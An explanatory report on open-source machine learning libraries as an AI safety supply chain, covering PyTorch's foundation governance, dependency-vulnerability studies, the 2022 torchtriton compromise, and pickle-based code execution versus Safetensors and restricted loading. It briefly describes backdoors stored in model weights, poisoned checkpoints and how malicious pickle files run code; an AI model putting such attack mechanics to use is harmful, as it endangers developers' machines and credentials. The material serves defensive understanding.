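# Open-source machine learning libraries as a supply chain for AI safety

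## What machine learning libraries do and how they can affect AI safety

A software library is reusable code that other programs call. Machine learning libraries provide the code that nearly every AI developer needs for multiplying large arrays of numbers on graphics processors (GPUs), calculating how to adjust a model's weights, splitting a job over hundreds of machines, and answering requests once the model is finished. Programmers call a library a framework when it is large enough to shape the whole program that uses it. Most of the important machine learning libraries are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change their code. The software supply chain of a finished AI system consists of the projects, people and services through which this code reaches it.

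Machine learning libraries provide the code that trains, loads and runs AI models. A model is a file of numbers and can't do anything without this code. A flaw or bad setting in the code can undo careful safety work on a model, and because developers share the same libraries, it can do so in many systems at once. Discussions of AI safety mostly concern what the model has learned and what it will refuse to do, rather than the code it depends on.

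### One model from training to use

Mellum 2, a coding model that the software company JetBrains released in May 2026, is a useful example because its developers described their training software in detail. Training starts with a data loader, which feeds text to the GPUs in batches. Many teams use the DataLoader that comes with PyTorch, the most common training framework, but JetBrains built its own. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes a background program that fetches prepared text from storage in France and puts it in a queue, from which GPUs in the United States draw their batches.

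The training framework runs the model on a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the weights. JetBrains used a framework based on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for very large models, which runs on PyTorch. The main training run covered about 10.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. This takes several libraries at once. Ray, a library for distributed computing, starts and coordinates processes across the machines. *MOLT* (2026), which presents a small framework for this kind of training, gives a clear account of the loop:

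1. An agent program sends a request to vLLM, which generates tokens and returns them with their probabilities.
2. The agent carries on, calling tools and the model in turn, until the task ends and it can return a reward.
3. The trainer, which holds the model as a PyTorch module, takes a batch of finished attempts and updates the weights.
4. The new weights go back to vLLM, and generation continues.

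Other developers have made similar choices. NVIDIA ran its own reinforcement learning, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a single Ray cluster, with Megatron for training and vLLM for generation. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), in *Olmo 3* (2025), also used vLLM for generation but trained with DeepSpeed instead of Megatron.

A checkpoint stores the finished weights. Checkpoints are usually shared in Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main hub for open models. Training libraries often use their own layout and convert the checkpoint at the end. For example, Ai2's library Olmo-core, described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), can export a checkpoint to a Hugging Face model definition.

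An operator runs a model by loading its checkpoint into an inference server, such as vLLM, which answers requests. On the download page of Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, the instructions for serving the model with vLLM start with installing vLLM through pip, Python's standard installer. An application may use models from several companies, and a gateway such as LiteLLM forwards its requests to each provider and holds the API keys for all of them.

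### Packages, registries and releases

Developers install libraries as packages, which are named and versioned bundles of code, from a public service called a package registry. Python's registry is PyPI. Most packages need other packages to run, called dependencies, which often have dependencies of their own, and the installer fetches them all. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, from data collection to serving. The projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, and following every chain of dependencies to its end gives 11,508. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the dependencies add another 309 million, so a developer who chooses these projects also gets nearly four lines of dependency code for each line of project code. No one company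 runs exactly this stack, so the totals only indicate scale.

Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, but only its maintainers have the right to accept changes and publish releases. In most large projects, an automated release pipeline then builds, signs and uploads the new version. The pipeline has to hold the credentials for these steps, which makes it worth attacking. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that in AI a single pipeline may build server images, publish Python packages, export checkpoints and deploy serving settings, so one break-in can reach every stage.

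Users' defences include pinning and signing. Pinning means fixing the exact version of a dependency, usually in a lockfile that lists every package in the installation. A pinned system will not automatically install a malicious new release, but it will also keep an old flaw until someone updates the pinned version. Signing lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not been altered since it was signed. It does not protect against an attacker who has compromised the release pipeline, because the pipeline will sign the malicious version like any other.

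Ordinary software allows a stronger check, in which an outsider rebuilds the package from its source code and compares the result, bit for bit, with the published file. This does not work for trained models, because the order in which GPUs schedule their work varies, so rounding errors accumulate differently and two runs of the same training procedure end with different weights. A mismatch therefore does not show that a model was tampered with. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that someone who takes over a legitimate training cluster could produce a poisoned checkpoint whose signed records are all in order.

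Vulnerabilities, compromised releases, backdoors and ordinary bugs are easy to confuse. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use, and it has a CVE number once it is catalogued. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include weaknesses that someone triggers by accident. A compromised release is an official version into which an attacker has put malicious code, as happened to LiteLLM in 2026. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into software or a trained model. In a model, it may involve no suspicious code, because it is stored in the weights and triggered by a particular input. An ordinary bug is a mistake that can do damage without an attacker.

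The categories overlap, since a compromised release may well contain a backdoor, but the remedies differ. Maintainers can patch a vulnerability or a bug. After a compromised release, users must also replace every key that the malicious code could have read. Software updates do not remove a backdoor in a model's weights.

### How a library can affect safety

A library can expose credentials, weights or machines to an attacker. It can also change what a model learns or outputs, and it can include or omit safeguards.

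The damage from exposure depends on where the malicious code runs. In a gateway, it can read the keys to every model provider the application uses. In an inference server, it can reach the weights, and in a system like Ray, it can reach every machine in the cluster. Stolen weights are a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because whoever has them can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it where the developer can't monitor it.

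Changes in what a model learns or outputs are harder to notice. Mellum 2 offers a measured example. During reinforcement learning, vLLM generates a token with some probability, and the training library later computes the probability of that same token from the same weights. Kojic and colleagues track the ratio of the two:

ρ = (probability in the trainer) / (probability in the inference engine)

With identical weights, ρ should be exactly 1, but it wasn't, even before any update to the model. The main reason is that Mellum 2 has a router that sends each token to 8 of 64 sub-networks called experts, and it sometimes picks a different expert in the trainer than in vLLM. Rounding adds more noise. To deal with this, the developers ignored any token whose ratio fell below 0.5 or above 5 during training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of disagreement between Megatron-LM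 and SGLang, a rival of vLLM, for a model trained on AMD chips.

The same model can therefore behave slightly differently depending on the software that runs it. This matters for safety testing because a developer may test a model on one inference server and a customer may deploy it on another. How much it matters is unclear. Kojic and colleagues measured the mismatch because they wanted to make training stable, and they did not measure its effect on refusals or other safety behaviour.

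A library's default settings can also affect how well training works. JetBrains tested Muon, a method for updating weights, on a 7-billion-parameter model. With Megatron's default scale factor of 1.0, training failed immediately; with 0.2, it did better than with the usual method. On a second model with a different design, both settings worked and the default did slightly better. The failure on the first model was obvious, and somebody fixed it. Cesarano and Monperrus worry more about failures in which an update changes a system's answers while the system keeps running, raises no error and shows normal response times.

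Some libraries exist to provide safeguards. Guardrails AI, for instance, checks a model's output against rules and can block it, rewrite it or have the model try again. A system with such a filter may behave quite differently from the model alone, and the list of rules itself becomes critical to safety. An inference server can run without a filter, and if the operator doesn't add one, the only protection is what the model learned in training. Studying the model alone cannot settle whether a widely used library should turn on a filter by default, or whether doing so achieves much when any user can edit the code.

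### Dependence on a few packages

Trouble in one library can spread to the packages that depend on it. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) has the largest count of these dependencies. It searched PyPI and NPM, the registry for JavaScript, by keyword and kept 13,486 packages related to language models, with 28,704 dependency links between them. A language model did most of the sorting, and a manual check of 270 packages found it right 94.8% of the time. Gateways were the largest category, at 23.47% of the packages.

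About 99.3% of the packages had fewer than five others depending on them directly. The five most used packages averaged 1,207 dependents and accounted for 37.3% of all downstream chains. OpenAI's client library led with 1,891 direct dependents, ahead of the data-analysis library pandas with 1,864. Hugging Face's Transformers, which loads and runs models, had 1,043.

Hu and colleagues then traced 180 known vulnerabilities through these links. On average, a vulnerability reached 8.3 packages at one step, 142.1 at two steps and 237.8 at three. The medians were much lower, at 3, 5 and 31, because a few vulnerabilities in central packages reached far more packages than most did. One flaw in versions of Transformers before 4.36.0 (CVE-2023-6730) reached 1,336 downstream packages. A package counts as reached if it depends on the vulnerable package, directly or through other packages, but it may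 be in no danger if it never calls the faulty function.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public code of 52 open language models. The code used 482 packages, 60.1% of which appeared in only one repository. The study counts 33 repositories with a file of required versions (elsewhere it gives 30), and 25 of the 33 (75.8%) allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Of the 22 version requirements for Transformers, 18 allowed a vulnerable version.

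The study also found that 19.8% of exact pins pointed to a vulnerable version, compared with 28.5% of looser requirements, such as "this version or newer". The comparison is not quite fair to the looser requirements, because Liu and colleagues counted one as vulnerable if any version in its range was. Someone installing from a looser requirement today would normally get the newest version allowed, often with the flaw repaired, whereas an exact pin to a vulnerable version always installs that version.

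Only 9 of the 52 repositories had any accepted change that addressed a vulnerability. When maintainers updated a dependency, they did so a median of 11 days after the fixed version came out. The median time from a vulnerability's first appearance in a package to its public disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

The 75.8% figure is good evidence that people publish AI code with outdated requirements, but weak evidence about how many working systems an attacker could break into. The repositories are for published models and were created in 2021 on average. Some probably contain code that a research team released with a paper and then stopped maintaining. The study does not cover companies running live services, which may or may not keep their packages in better order. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether an attacker could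 use any of the flaws in practice.

### Who can change a library, and who pays when it fails

This concentration makes governance important, because a few people can change code that thousands of other projects rely on. Those people answer to different kinds of bodies. The three most used packages in the count by Hu and colleagues are OpenAI's client library, which the company controls; Transformers, whose core developers work for Hugging Face; and pandas, which is a community project. PyTorch, which began at Meta, now belongs to a foundation.

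Making such a library safer mostly benefits people who do not maintain it. If a maintainer spends a month securing the release pipeline, every company that installs the package benefits, including those that contribute nothing. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, calls the burdens on open-source maintainers unsustainable and suggests that agents could do some of the checking.

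When a library fails, the harm falls on people other than its maintainers. Operators lose keys and data, and their users may get a system whose protections have stopped working. The maintainers usually have no legal obligation to them. For example, the Apache 2.0 licence, under which Ray and vLLM are available, disclaims warranty and liability. The maintainers are best placed to prevent a failure but have little financial reason to do so. The people who would be harmed often do not know that the library exists.

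## PyTorch: who controls and pays for a shared framework

Meta (then Facebook) released PyTorch in 2016 and ran it for six years. In September 2022 it handed the framework to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. Competing companies now fund PyTorch together through a new body, the PyTorch Foundation, but Meta's staff have kept a large role in writing the code. For safety, the question is whether anyone in this arrangement has both a reason and the power to make PyTorch more secure.

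### From one company to a foundation

The Linux Foundation (2022) announced the move on 12 September with six founding members: AMD, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA. Meta (2022) promised that the code and its technical governance would stay the same, and that the company would keep investing in PyTorch and using it as its main framework. At first, then, the move changed who owned the project more than who worked on it. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of companies that donate AI software, reports that the foundation manages the website, the GitHub repository and the social media accounts, and pays for hosting and events, while the maintainers run the technical side as before.

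Meta had already gained from letting others use PyTorch. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024), which compares PyTorch with Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers, notes that Mark Zuckerberg has spoken publicly about the improvements outside developers contribute. A neutral owner probably makes rivals more willing to contribute, because they are no longer working on a project that a competitor owns.

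The PyTorch Foundation began with PyTorch alone and added three projects in 2025 (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). Two more had joined by April 2026, when *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) listed six projects in total.

| Project | What it does | Where it came from | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Trains and runs models | Meta | 2022 |
| vLLM | Serves finished models | University of California, Berkeley | 2025 |
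| DeepSpeed | Trains very large models | Microsoft | 2025 |
| Ray | Spreads work over many machines | Berkeley, then the company Anyscale | 2025 |
| Helion | Language for writing fast GPU code | Meta | 2026 |
| Safetensors | File format for weights that cannot run code when loaded | Hugging Face | 2026 |

One foundation therefore hosts software for almost every step between training a model and answering a user's request. Each project keeps its own technical leaders.

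### Who decides on the code

PyTorch has three levels of maintainers. Each module maintainer looks after one part of the library, such as the optimisers that update a model's weights. Core maintainers oversee the module maintainers and set the overall direction, and a lead core maintainer decides anything the others leave unsettled. Anyone who contributes enough can become a maintainer. PyTorch keeps these roles strictly separate from the foundation's business side, so that no person or company can "buy their way into" technical decisions.

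According to *Alban Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki are now PyTorch Core Maintainers*, a forum announcement from before the 2026 change of lead, five of the seven core maintainers worked for Meta, one for NVIDIA and one for Fireworks.ai, a company that sells access to models. The official list of maintainers does not include employers. The seven core maintainers had the final say on every technical decision in the main PyTorch repository. Core maintainers keep their position if they change jobs, so Meta could not have replaced its five by moving them to other work, but it could still have decided how much of their working day went to PyTorch.

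Soumith Chintala, who led the project for years, tested the rule about changing jobs by leaving Meta. *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (Chintala, 2025) lists designer, product manager, documentation writer and release engineer among the jobs Chintala had done for the project over time. Chintala remained lead for several months after announcing the departure, until the core maintainers met on 2 May 2026 and chose Alban Desmaison to take over, according to *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. Desmaison was one of the five Meta employees in the earlier announcement.

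The maintainer list that PyTorch (2026) updated in June includes few or no active maintainers for some parts of the project. Five people, including Desmaison, maintain the system that builds and tests PyTorch. Everyone listed for sparse matrices, Fourier transforms and Windows support is labelled "emeritus", meaning that they have stepped back. Other maintainers can still accept fixes to that code, but no one is obviously responsible for handling a security report about it.

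### What membership buys

The charter, which forms part of the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, sets the prices. Since January 2026 they have been as follows:

| Level | Yearly fee | Seats on the Governing Board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, for at least two years | One each |
| Gold | $150,000 | One for every three members |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | One for every ten members, up to three |
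| Associate (non-profits) | Free | One between them, if the board agrees |

A group of Gold or Silver members still gets one seat if it is too small to fill its quota. Members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which charges most companies a separate fee.

The board approves the budget and normally decides by simple majority, in private meetings. It has no say over who becomes a maintainer or which licence the code carries. However, it can remove PyTorch's lead maintainer by a four-fifths vote, which gives the business side a last resort against the technical side. On a board of 13, removal would take 11 votes, so no single company could force it through.

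The PyTorch Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed 13 people in autumn 2026, with Andrew Wafaa of the chip designer Arm as chair. At least nine worked for companies that design their own processors, including NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google, AWS and Huawei. Three seats were only weeks old and belonged to new Platinum members. The Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon joined in September, and the cloud company Nebius in October.

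Hugging Face's representative holds a seat on behalf of the Gold members. If the other 12 representatives all hold Platinum seats, the fees for those seats total $4.2 million a year, or $350,000 each, which is modest for software that so much of the industry relies on. A large technology company spends roughly as much as one Platinum fee on an experienced engineer, so the members probably contribute more through the staff they assign to the project.

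Companies also provide machines for PyTorch's continuous integration system, which builds and tests every proposed change and needs a lot of expensive hardware. In February 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026), which then had 33 members, acknowledged that the system would not be sustainable without engineers and hardware from member companies and partners, naming Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

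Membership also brings some technical influence, despite the rule against buying one's way in. Platinum members appoint people to the Technical Advisory Council, which coordinates the hosted projects and recommends how the board should divide resources between them. In its welcome guide, the PyTorch Foundation offers members the chance to "influence technical priorities, approaches, and code" and to see unfinished work early. This offer is only just compatible with the rule. A company cannot buy a maintainer's vote, but it can hire engineers, choose what they work on and wait for some of them to become maintainers.

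Contributor counts do not show who has this kind of influence. The Linux Foundation reports that more than 12,000 people and 2,000 organisations have contributed to PyTorch, but someone who corrected a spelling mistake counts the same as someone who has worked on the compiler full time for five years.

### What maintainers have reason to work on

The companies on the board have a reason to pay for some kinds of work. If PyTorch runs badly on AMD's chips, AMD sells fewer chips, so it pays engineers to fix that and gets most of the benefit. The PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026) describes several such projects. Google worked with Meta to make PyTorch run directly on Google's processors, AWS released similar software for its Trainium chips, and IBM and AMD presented compiler work for their own chips.

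Security work, by contrast, benefits everyone who installs the library. If AMD paid for it, NVIDIA's customers would gain too, and AMD would have nothing to sell as a result, so each company does best if another one pays. The work is also hard to show to a manager, because success means that nothing happens.

This argument is weaker for members that use PyTorch so heavily that a serious compromise would hurt them badly, such as Meta, which trains its own models with it. But a company of that size can also protect itself privately, for instance by checking the source code and building its own copy, which doesn't protect a university laboratory that installs the public package.

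The work the foundation celebrates fits the argument fairly well. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) covers the hosted projects' third quarter, and most of its news is about speed, new releases and support for more hardware. vLLM, which puts out a new version every two weeks, made one new model run 5.3 times faster within three weeks of the model's release. At its October conference, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) gave awards to 15 contributors in nine categories. The categories included innovation, code review, documentation and bug fixing, but none was specifically for security.

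Awards and quarterly updates are publicity, though, and maintainers often handle security reports in private. The foundation also has a Security working group, one of five working groups in February 2026, and it adopted Safetensors largely because the format removes a known danger. Some security work clearly gets done, but it would take a wider survey to show whether it is less than in comparable projects.

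### Comparing PyTorch with other projects

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz carried out such a survey in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*. They collected 549,635 issues and pull requests (reports of problems and proposed changes) from the 50 most popular deep learning projects on GitHub as of October 2024. One language model picked out discussions that might concern a safeguard against supply-chain attacks, and a stronger one then identified the safeguard. Two researchers checked a sample of 200 pull requests by hand and found that the models had caught 97.8% of the relevant ones, and that 78.9% of those the models flagged were relevant.

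| Project | Discussions that mention a safeguard | Share of all discussions |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning | 743 | 4.31% |
| Transformers | 883 | 3.06% |
| TensorFlow | 1,108 | 1.83% |
| PyTorch | 1,668 | 1.40% |
| Keras | 160 | 0.87% |

PyTorch came 38th out of 50. The basic frameworks generally scored lower than the projects built on them, which is worrying because so much depends on them. The researchers repeated the count for 50 popular Linux-related projects outside machine learning and found a similar spread. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, scored 2.78%.

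Incentives like those described above would produce this pattern, because they apply to nearly all open-source software. The study gives no sign that machine learning maintainers care less than others. Gao and colleagues argue that being average is not good enough in machine learning, because malicious code can weaken a model without doing anything an ordinary security scanner would detect.

Much of the apparent attention to security was also accidental. Version pinning was the most common safeguard, and 21 of the 50 projects had at least ten discussions relevant to it. The researchers read the discussions and found that most contributors wanted reproducible results and had not been thinking about attackers.

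They also measured the share of closed security-related pull requests that maintainers had merged. Most projects merged around 75–90%, but PyTorch merged far fewer. In one case, a contributor proposed removing an optional package called fsspec from PyTorch's requirements to reduce the risk of an attack. A maintainer replied that fsspec was small and that many users now needed the features that relied on it, and the project rejected the change. That may well have been a reasonable decision about one small package. But the maintainer was weighing a definite inconvenience to the project against an unlikely disaster for its users, and hundreds of such decisions could add up to a long list of dependencies.

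The low merge rate may be an underestimate. A bot adds most accepted changes to PyTorch, and GitHub then shows their pull requests as closed instead of merged, so a count based on GitHub's label would miss them.

The share of discussions is also a rough measure. PyTorch had more security discussions than TensorFlow, but its percentage is low partly because people discuss so much else there. The survey is good evidence that maintainers seldom talk about supply-chain attacks in public, but much weaker evidence of how well they have protected their projects.

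### The December 2022 compromise

Preventive squatting, which means registering a package name before an attacker can, was the safeguard that came last in the survey. Each of the 50 projects had fewer than ten discussions about it. PyTorch had already used it after an attack that exploited an unregistered name.

Developers who want PyTorch's latest code can install a nightly build, which the project produces automatically every day. In December 2022 the Linux nightly builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server and had not registered on PyPI. In what security researchers call dependency confusion, someone else uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, and pip fetched that one instead.

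According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, Linux users who installed a nightly build through pip between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It collected files and system information and sent them to an outsider (Wiz, *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise*, 2022). The person behind it later claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data. Victims could not check this, so they still needed to replace their keys and passwords.

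PyTorch published a notice on 30 December telling users to uninstall the affected packages. The stable releases, which most people use, had never included torchtriton. The project replaced the dependency with one under a new name and registered that name on PyPI with a placeholder package so that nobody else could claim it.

The gap probably existed because nobody had the job of looking for it. A shortage of money does not explain it, since registering a name is free and takes a few minutes. The attacker did not need to break into PyTorch's repository or change its code, so even a careful review of every pull request would not have caught the problem.

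### When maintainers start companies

Some maintainers have found another source of money by starting or joining companies. Several of vLLM's creators founded Inferact, which announced $150 million in seed funding in January 2026. Developers of the rival server SGLang started RadixArk at about the same time. The team behind llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, joined Hugging Face in February.

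Investors' money lets maintainers work full time on software they might otherwise have maintained between academic papers. It may also improve security, because business customers ask about security before they sign a contract. But a company that gives away its main product has to sell something else, and may be tempted to reserve useful protections for paying customers.

Control changed less for vLLM than for SGLang and llama.cpp. Under the PyTorch Foundation's charter, the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks of hosted projects, so Inferact can employ vLLM's leading developers without owning the project's name. SGLang belongs only to the foundation's looser "ecosystem" of projects, and llama.cpp's main developers now work for the company that develops Transformers. Users of each of these two projects depend more on one company's good behaviour, although the open licences would let them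 copy the code and keep developing it without that company.

Maintainers also move between existing companies and keep their project roles. Olatunji Ruwase co-founded DeepSpeed at Microsoft and now works for the data company Snowflake, but he still represents DeepSpeed on the PyTorch Foundation's advisory council.

### Foundation or company control

A single owner can act quickly. If Google decided that TensorFlow needed ten security engineers, it could hire them and tell its own maintainers to cooperate. The PyTorch Foundation's board could fund the engineers but could not order maintainers to work with them. A single owner can also lose interest, or put future versions under a more restrictive licence. PyTorch's users are better protected against both, since several large companies would have to withdraw at the same time and the board cannot change the licence.

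There is little evidence so far that either company or foundation control leads to more attention to security. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, TensorFlow and Transformers, each controlled by one company, both scored higher than PyTorch. The maintainers of DeepSpeed, which still belonged to Microsoft at the time, had merged 90 of 97 closed security pull requests. These projects differ in size, age and purpose, so the figures cannot show that company control is better, but they are evidence against the idea that moving a project to a foundation makes it safer by itself. The 2022 compromise is little evidence either way, because it came 15 weeks after PyTorch moved to a foundation, when the same people were still running it in much the same way.

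A simple majority of the foundation's board can budget for security staff without interfering in technical decisions. Maintainers would still have to accept the staff's changes, as they would those of the outside auditors whom other programmes pay to examine open-source code. But all the members would share the cost, so they would be much less tempted to wait for someone else to pay.

Such spending goes further when one foundation hosts six projects, because one team could help protect all of their release pipelines. Hosting them together could also give an attacker a more valuable target. The foundation's plans for 2026 included moving more of the hosted projects onto its shared build and test system so that they could use the same expensive hardware. If the projects are not well separated there, a break-in that would once have affected only PyTorch could also reach vLLM or Ray.

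## PyTorch and Hugging Face loaders: files that can run code

PyTorch saves models using pickle, a part of Python's standard library. Opening a pickle file can run code that the file's author put there, so loading a stranger's model is risky even before the model generates any output. Hugging Face designed Safetensors, a file format that the PyTorch Foundation adopted in 2026, to replace this way of saving models.

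PyTorch made its loading function stricter by default in January 2025, and Hugging Face removed a similar danger from its Datasets library about six months later. Both changes broke working programs, and researchers have kept finding flaws in the stricter loaders.

### How opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle can save almost any Python object, which made it convenient for PyTorch and many other libraries. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python follows them when it loads the file.

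Suppose a program saves the date 5 December 2026. The instructions in the file will be roughly these:

1. Find the function that creates dates.
2. Take the numbers 2026, 12 and 5.
3. Call the function with those numbers.

The instructions can name almost any function on the computer. Someone could edit the file so that Python calls its print function with the word "Hello", and a person who opened the file to get a date would see that word on the screen. An attacker would pick a more harmful function, and it would run with all the permissions of the program that opened the file. The same file can also hold a complete set of weights, so the model may load and work normally afterwards.

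*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have publicised this danger since 2011. Attackers have used it on Hugging Face, where almost all known malicious models are pickle files. Some stole credentials and others gave an outsider control of the machine. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier monitoring that found 91 malicious models on the site in three months. That is a tiny share of the site's roughly two million models, but even one can do serious harm if someone loads it on a sensitive machine.

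### What Safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists each array of weights by name, with its number type, shape and position in the file, and the rest of the file is numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory without having to look up or call any function named in the file. Kellas and colleagues regard the format as secure and note that it has passed independent audits. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted version, reports that many leading models now use Safetensors by default.

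A Safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code that runs the model, so that code has to come from another source. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes it for common model designs, but for a new design the user has to get it elsewhere, often from the same stranger who supplied the weights.

Safetensors is also faster for most users, who download models and only need to read them. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared it with pickle on checkpoints from 11 models, and Safetensors read every one faster, by a factor of 1.24 to 1.87. Pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times faster at writing checkpoints of about 1 GiB or more, which saved nearly 8 seconds on the largest, at 18 GiB. A team that saves checkpoints throughout a long training run therefore has some reason to keep using pickle, and its risk is lower because it mostly opens files it made itself.

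Converting old models takes some work. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers were strongly interested in safe formats, but some complained that converted models behaved unexpectedly or would not load. In one project, developers discussed turning Safetensors off because their model could not use it.

### How common pickle files still are

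Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month at ten points over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file, and 21% stored their models only in pickle. The pickle-only repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and together received more than 400 million downloads a month.

Repositories with both formats had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but this figure is a poor measure of risk because download counts do not record which file people opened. Many authors keep the pickle file for users with older software.

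*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that pickle files are far less common in newer repositories. Of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files. The most popular of these files came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The two studies measured pickle use differently, so their percentages do not show that it fell from 44.9% to 9.3% in a year. Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age and identified formats by file extension, while Qin and colleagues included only new repositories and checked doubtful files individually. The most likely explanation for the gap is that most authors now choose a safer format for new models but leave their old files online. PyTorch therefore has to keep opening pickle files, and how it opens them still matters.

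### PyTorch changes its default

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, gained an option called `weights_only` in late 2022. With it on, PyTorch still follows the instructions in a pickle file, but it rejects any that name a function or object type outside an approved list. *Add weights_only option to torch.load (#86812)*, the change that introduced the option, approved basic Python types such as numbers, text and lists, along with PyTorch's own arrays and parameters. Most checkpoints need nothing else. PyTorch would refuse the date file at its first instruction, because the function that creates dates is not on the list.

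For more than two years, restricted loading was off unless a user turned it on. Version 2.4, released in July 2024, began warning users who had not chosen a setting. The developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* on 4 November 2024 that restricted loading would become the default in version 2.6. The announcement mentioned an intern at ByteDance who had reportedly attacked training on a large cluster, partly by hiding code in checkpoints. The developer claimed only that the change should "incrementally improve the safety" of loading. Version 2.6 came out on 29 January 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*.

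Checkpoints that contained only weights still loaded. Files that stored a whole model as a Python object now failed, as did many that included NumPy arrays or custom array types. The PyTorch error message listed two ways to continue if users trusted the source of the file. Setting `weights_only` to `False` takes a few seconds and "will likely succeed", but it may let the file run any code. Adding the rejected function to the approved list and trying again is safer, but a user may have to do this for several functions in the same file.

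A contributor called vviitani-amd proposed turning the restriction off throughout fairseq, Meta's library for translation and other language tasks, as a quick way to make it work as before. The developers of flair, a text-analysis library, turned the restriction off in their loading function. Someone who loads a model through flair may therefore have the newest PyTorch and still get no protection, without having chosen to turn it off.

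Operators can deal with this through a PyTorch environment variable, a setting made outside the code that applies to the whole program. It forces restricted loading everywhere, even where a library has explicitly turned it off. An operator can use it to overrule a library like flair, although flair's models will then stop loading. A second variable restores the old behaviour, but only where the code does not specify a setting.

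Kellas and colleagues estimated how many models the new default would block. They could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories, and compared the functions in each file with PyTorch's approved list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or type that was not on the list. These repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Only 36 functions and types caused all the failures, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

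PyTorch could make more models load by approving more functions, but each addition gives an attacker another function to use. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyses each library's source code to make a separate list of approved functions for that library. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, more than PyTorch's restricted mode did, and blocked all 84 malicious ones, while adding less than 3% to the loading time. But it still rejected a fifth of the harmless models, and a user whose model fails to load may well go back to the unrestricted mode.

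### Flaws in the restricted mode

For a while, restricted loading was less safe than its users thought. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, that let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only` on. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, noted in the advisory that PyTorch's documentation had treated the restricted mode as safe (Docker Scout, *CVE-2025-32434*).

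PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw and changed the default. The vulnerability record came out in April 2025, nearly three months after that release. The flaw mattered most to users of older versions who had turned on the option because they were opening files they did not trust.

The restricted mode later turned out to have a second flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory in any version before 2.10 and might then run code. Those versions include 2.6 to 2.9, which already used the restricted mode by default. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, also listed its own PyTorch 2.6 package as vulnerable.

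The restricted mode is still useful despite bugs like these, because it forces an attacker to find a flaw in PyTorch, and the maintainers can fix each flaw once somebody reports it. Without the restriction, pickle runs an attacker's code as a normal part of loading a file. PyTorch's developers have also become more cautious about what they promise. In October 2025 they added the limits of `weights_only` to the project's security policy and loading documentation, as the history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* shows.

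Libraries that use PyTorch can have loading flaws of their own. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reported a flaw in Hugging Face's library of image models that let a malicious checkpoint run code. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.0.26.

### Custom model code

Some models need code that Transformers does not include, so their authors put Python files in the repository next to the weights. Transformers will not run these files unless the user sets `trust_remote_code` to `True`. The author's code then has the same access to the computer as any other Python program the user runs, whether the weights are in Safetensors or pickle.

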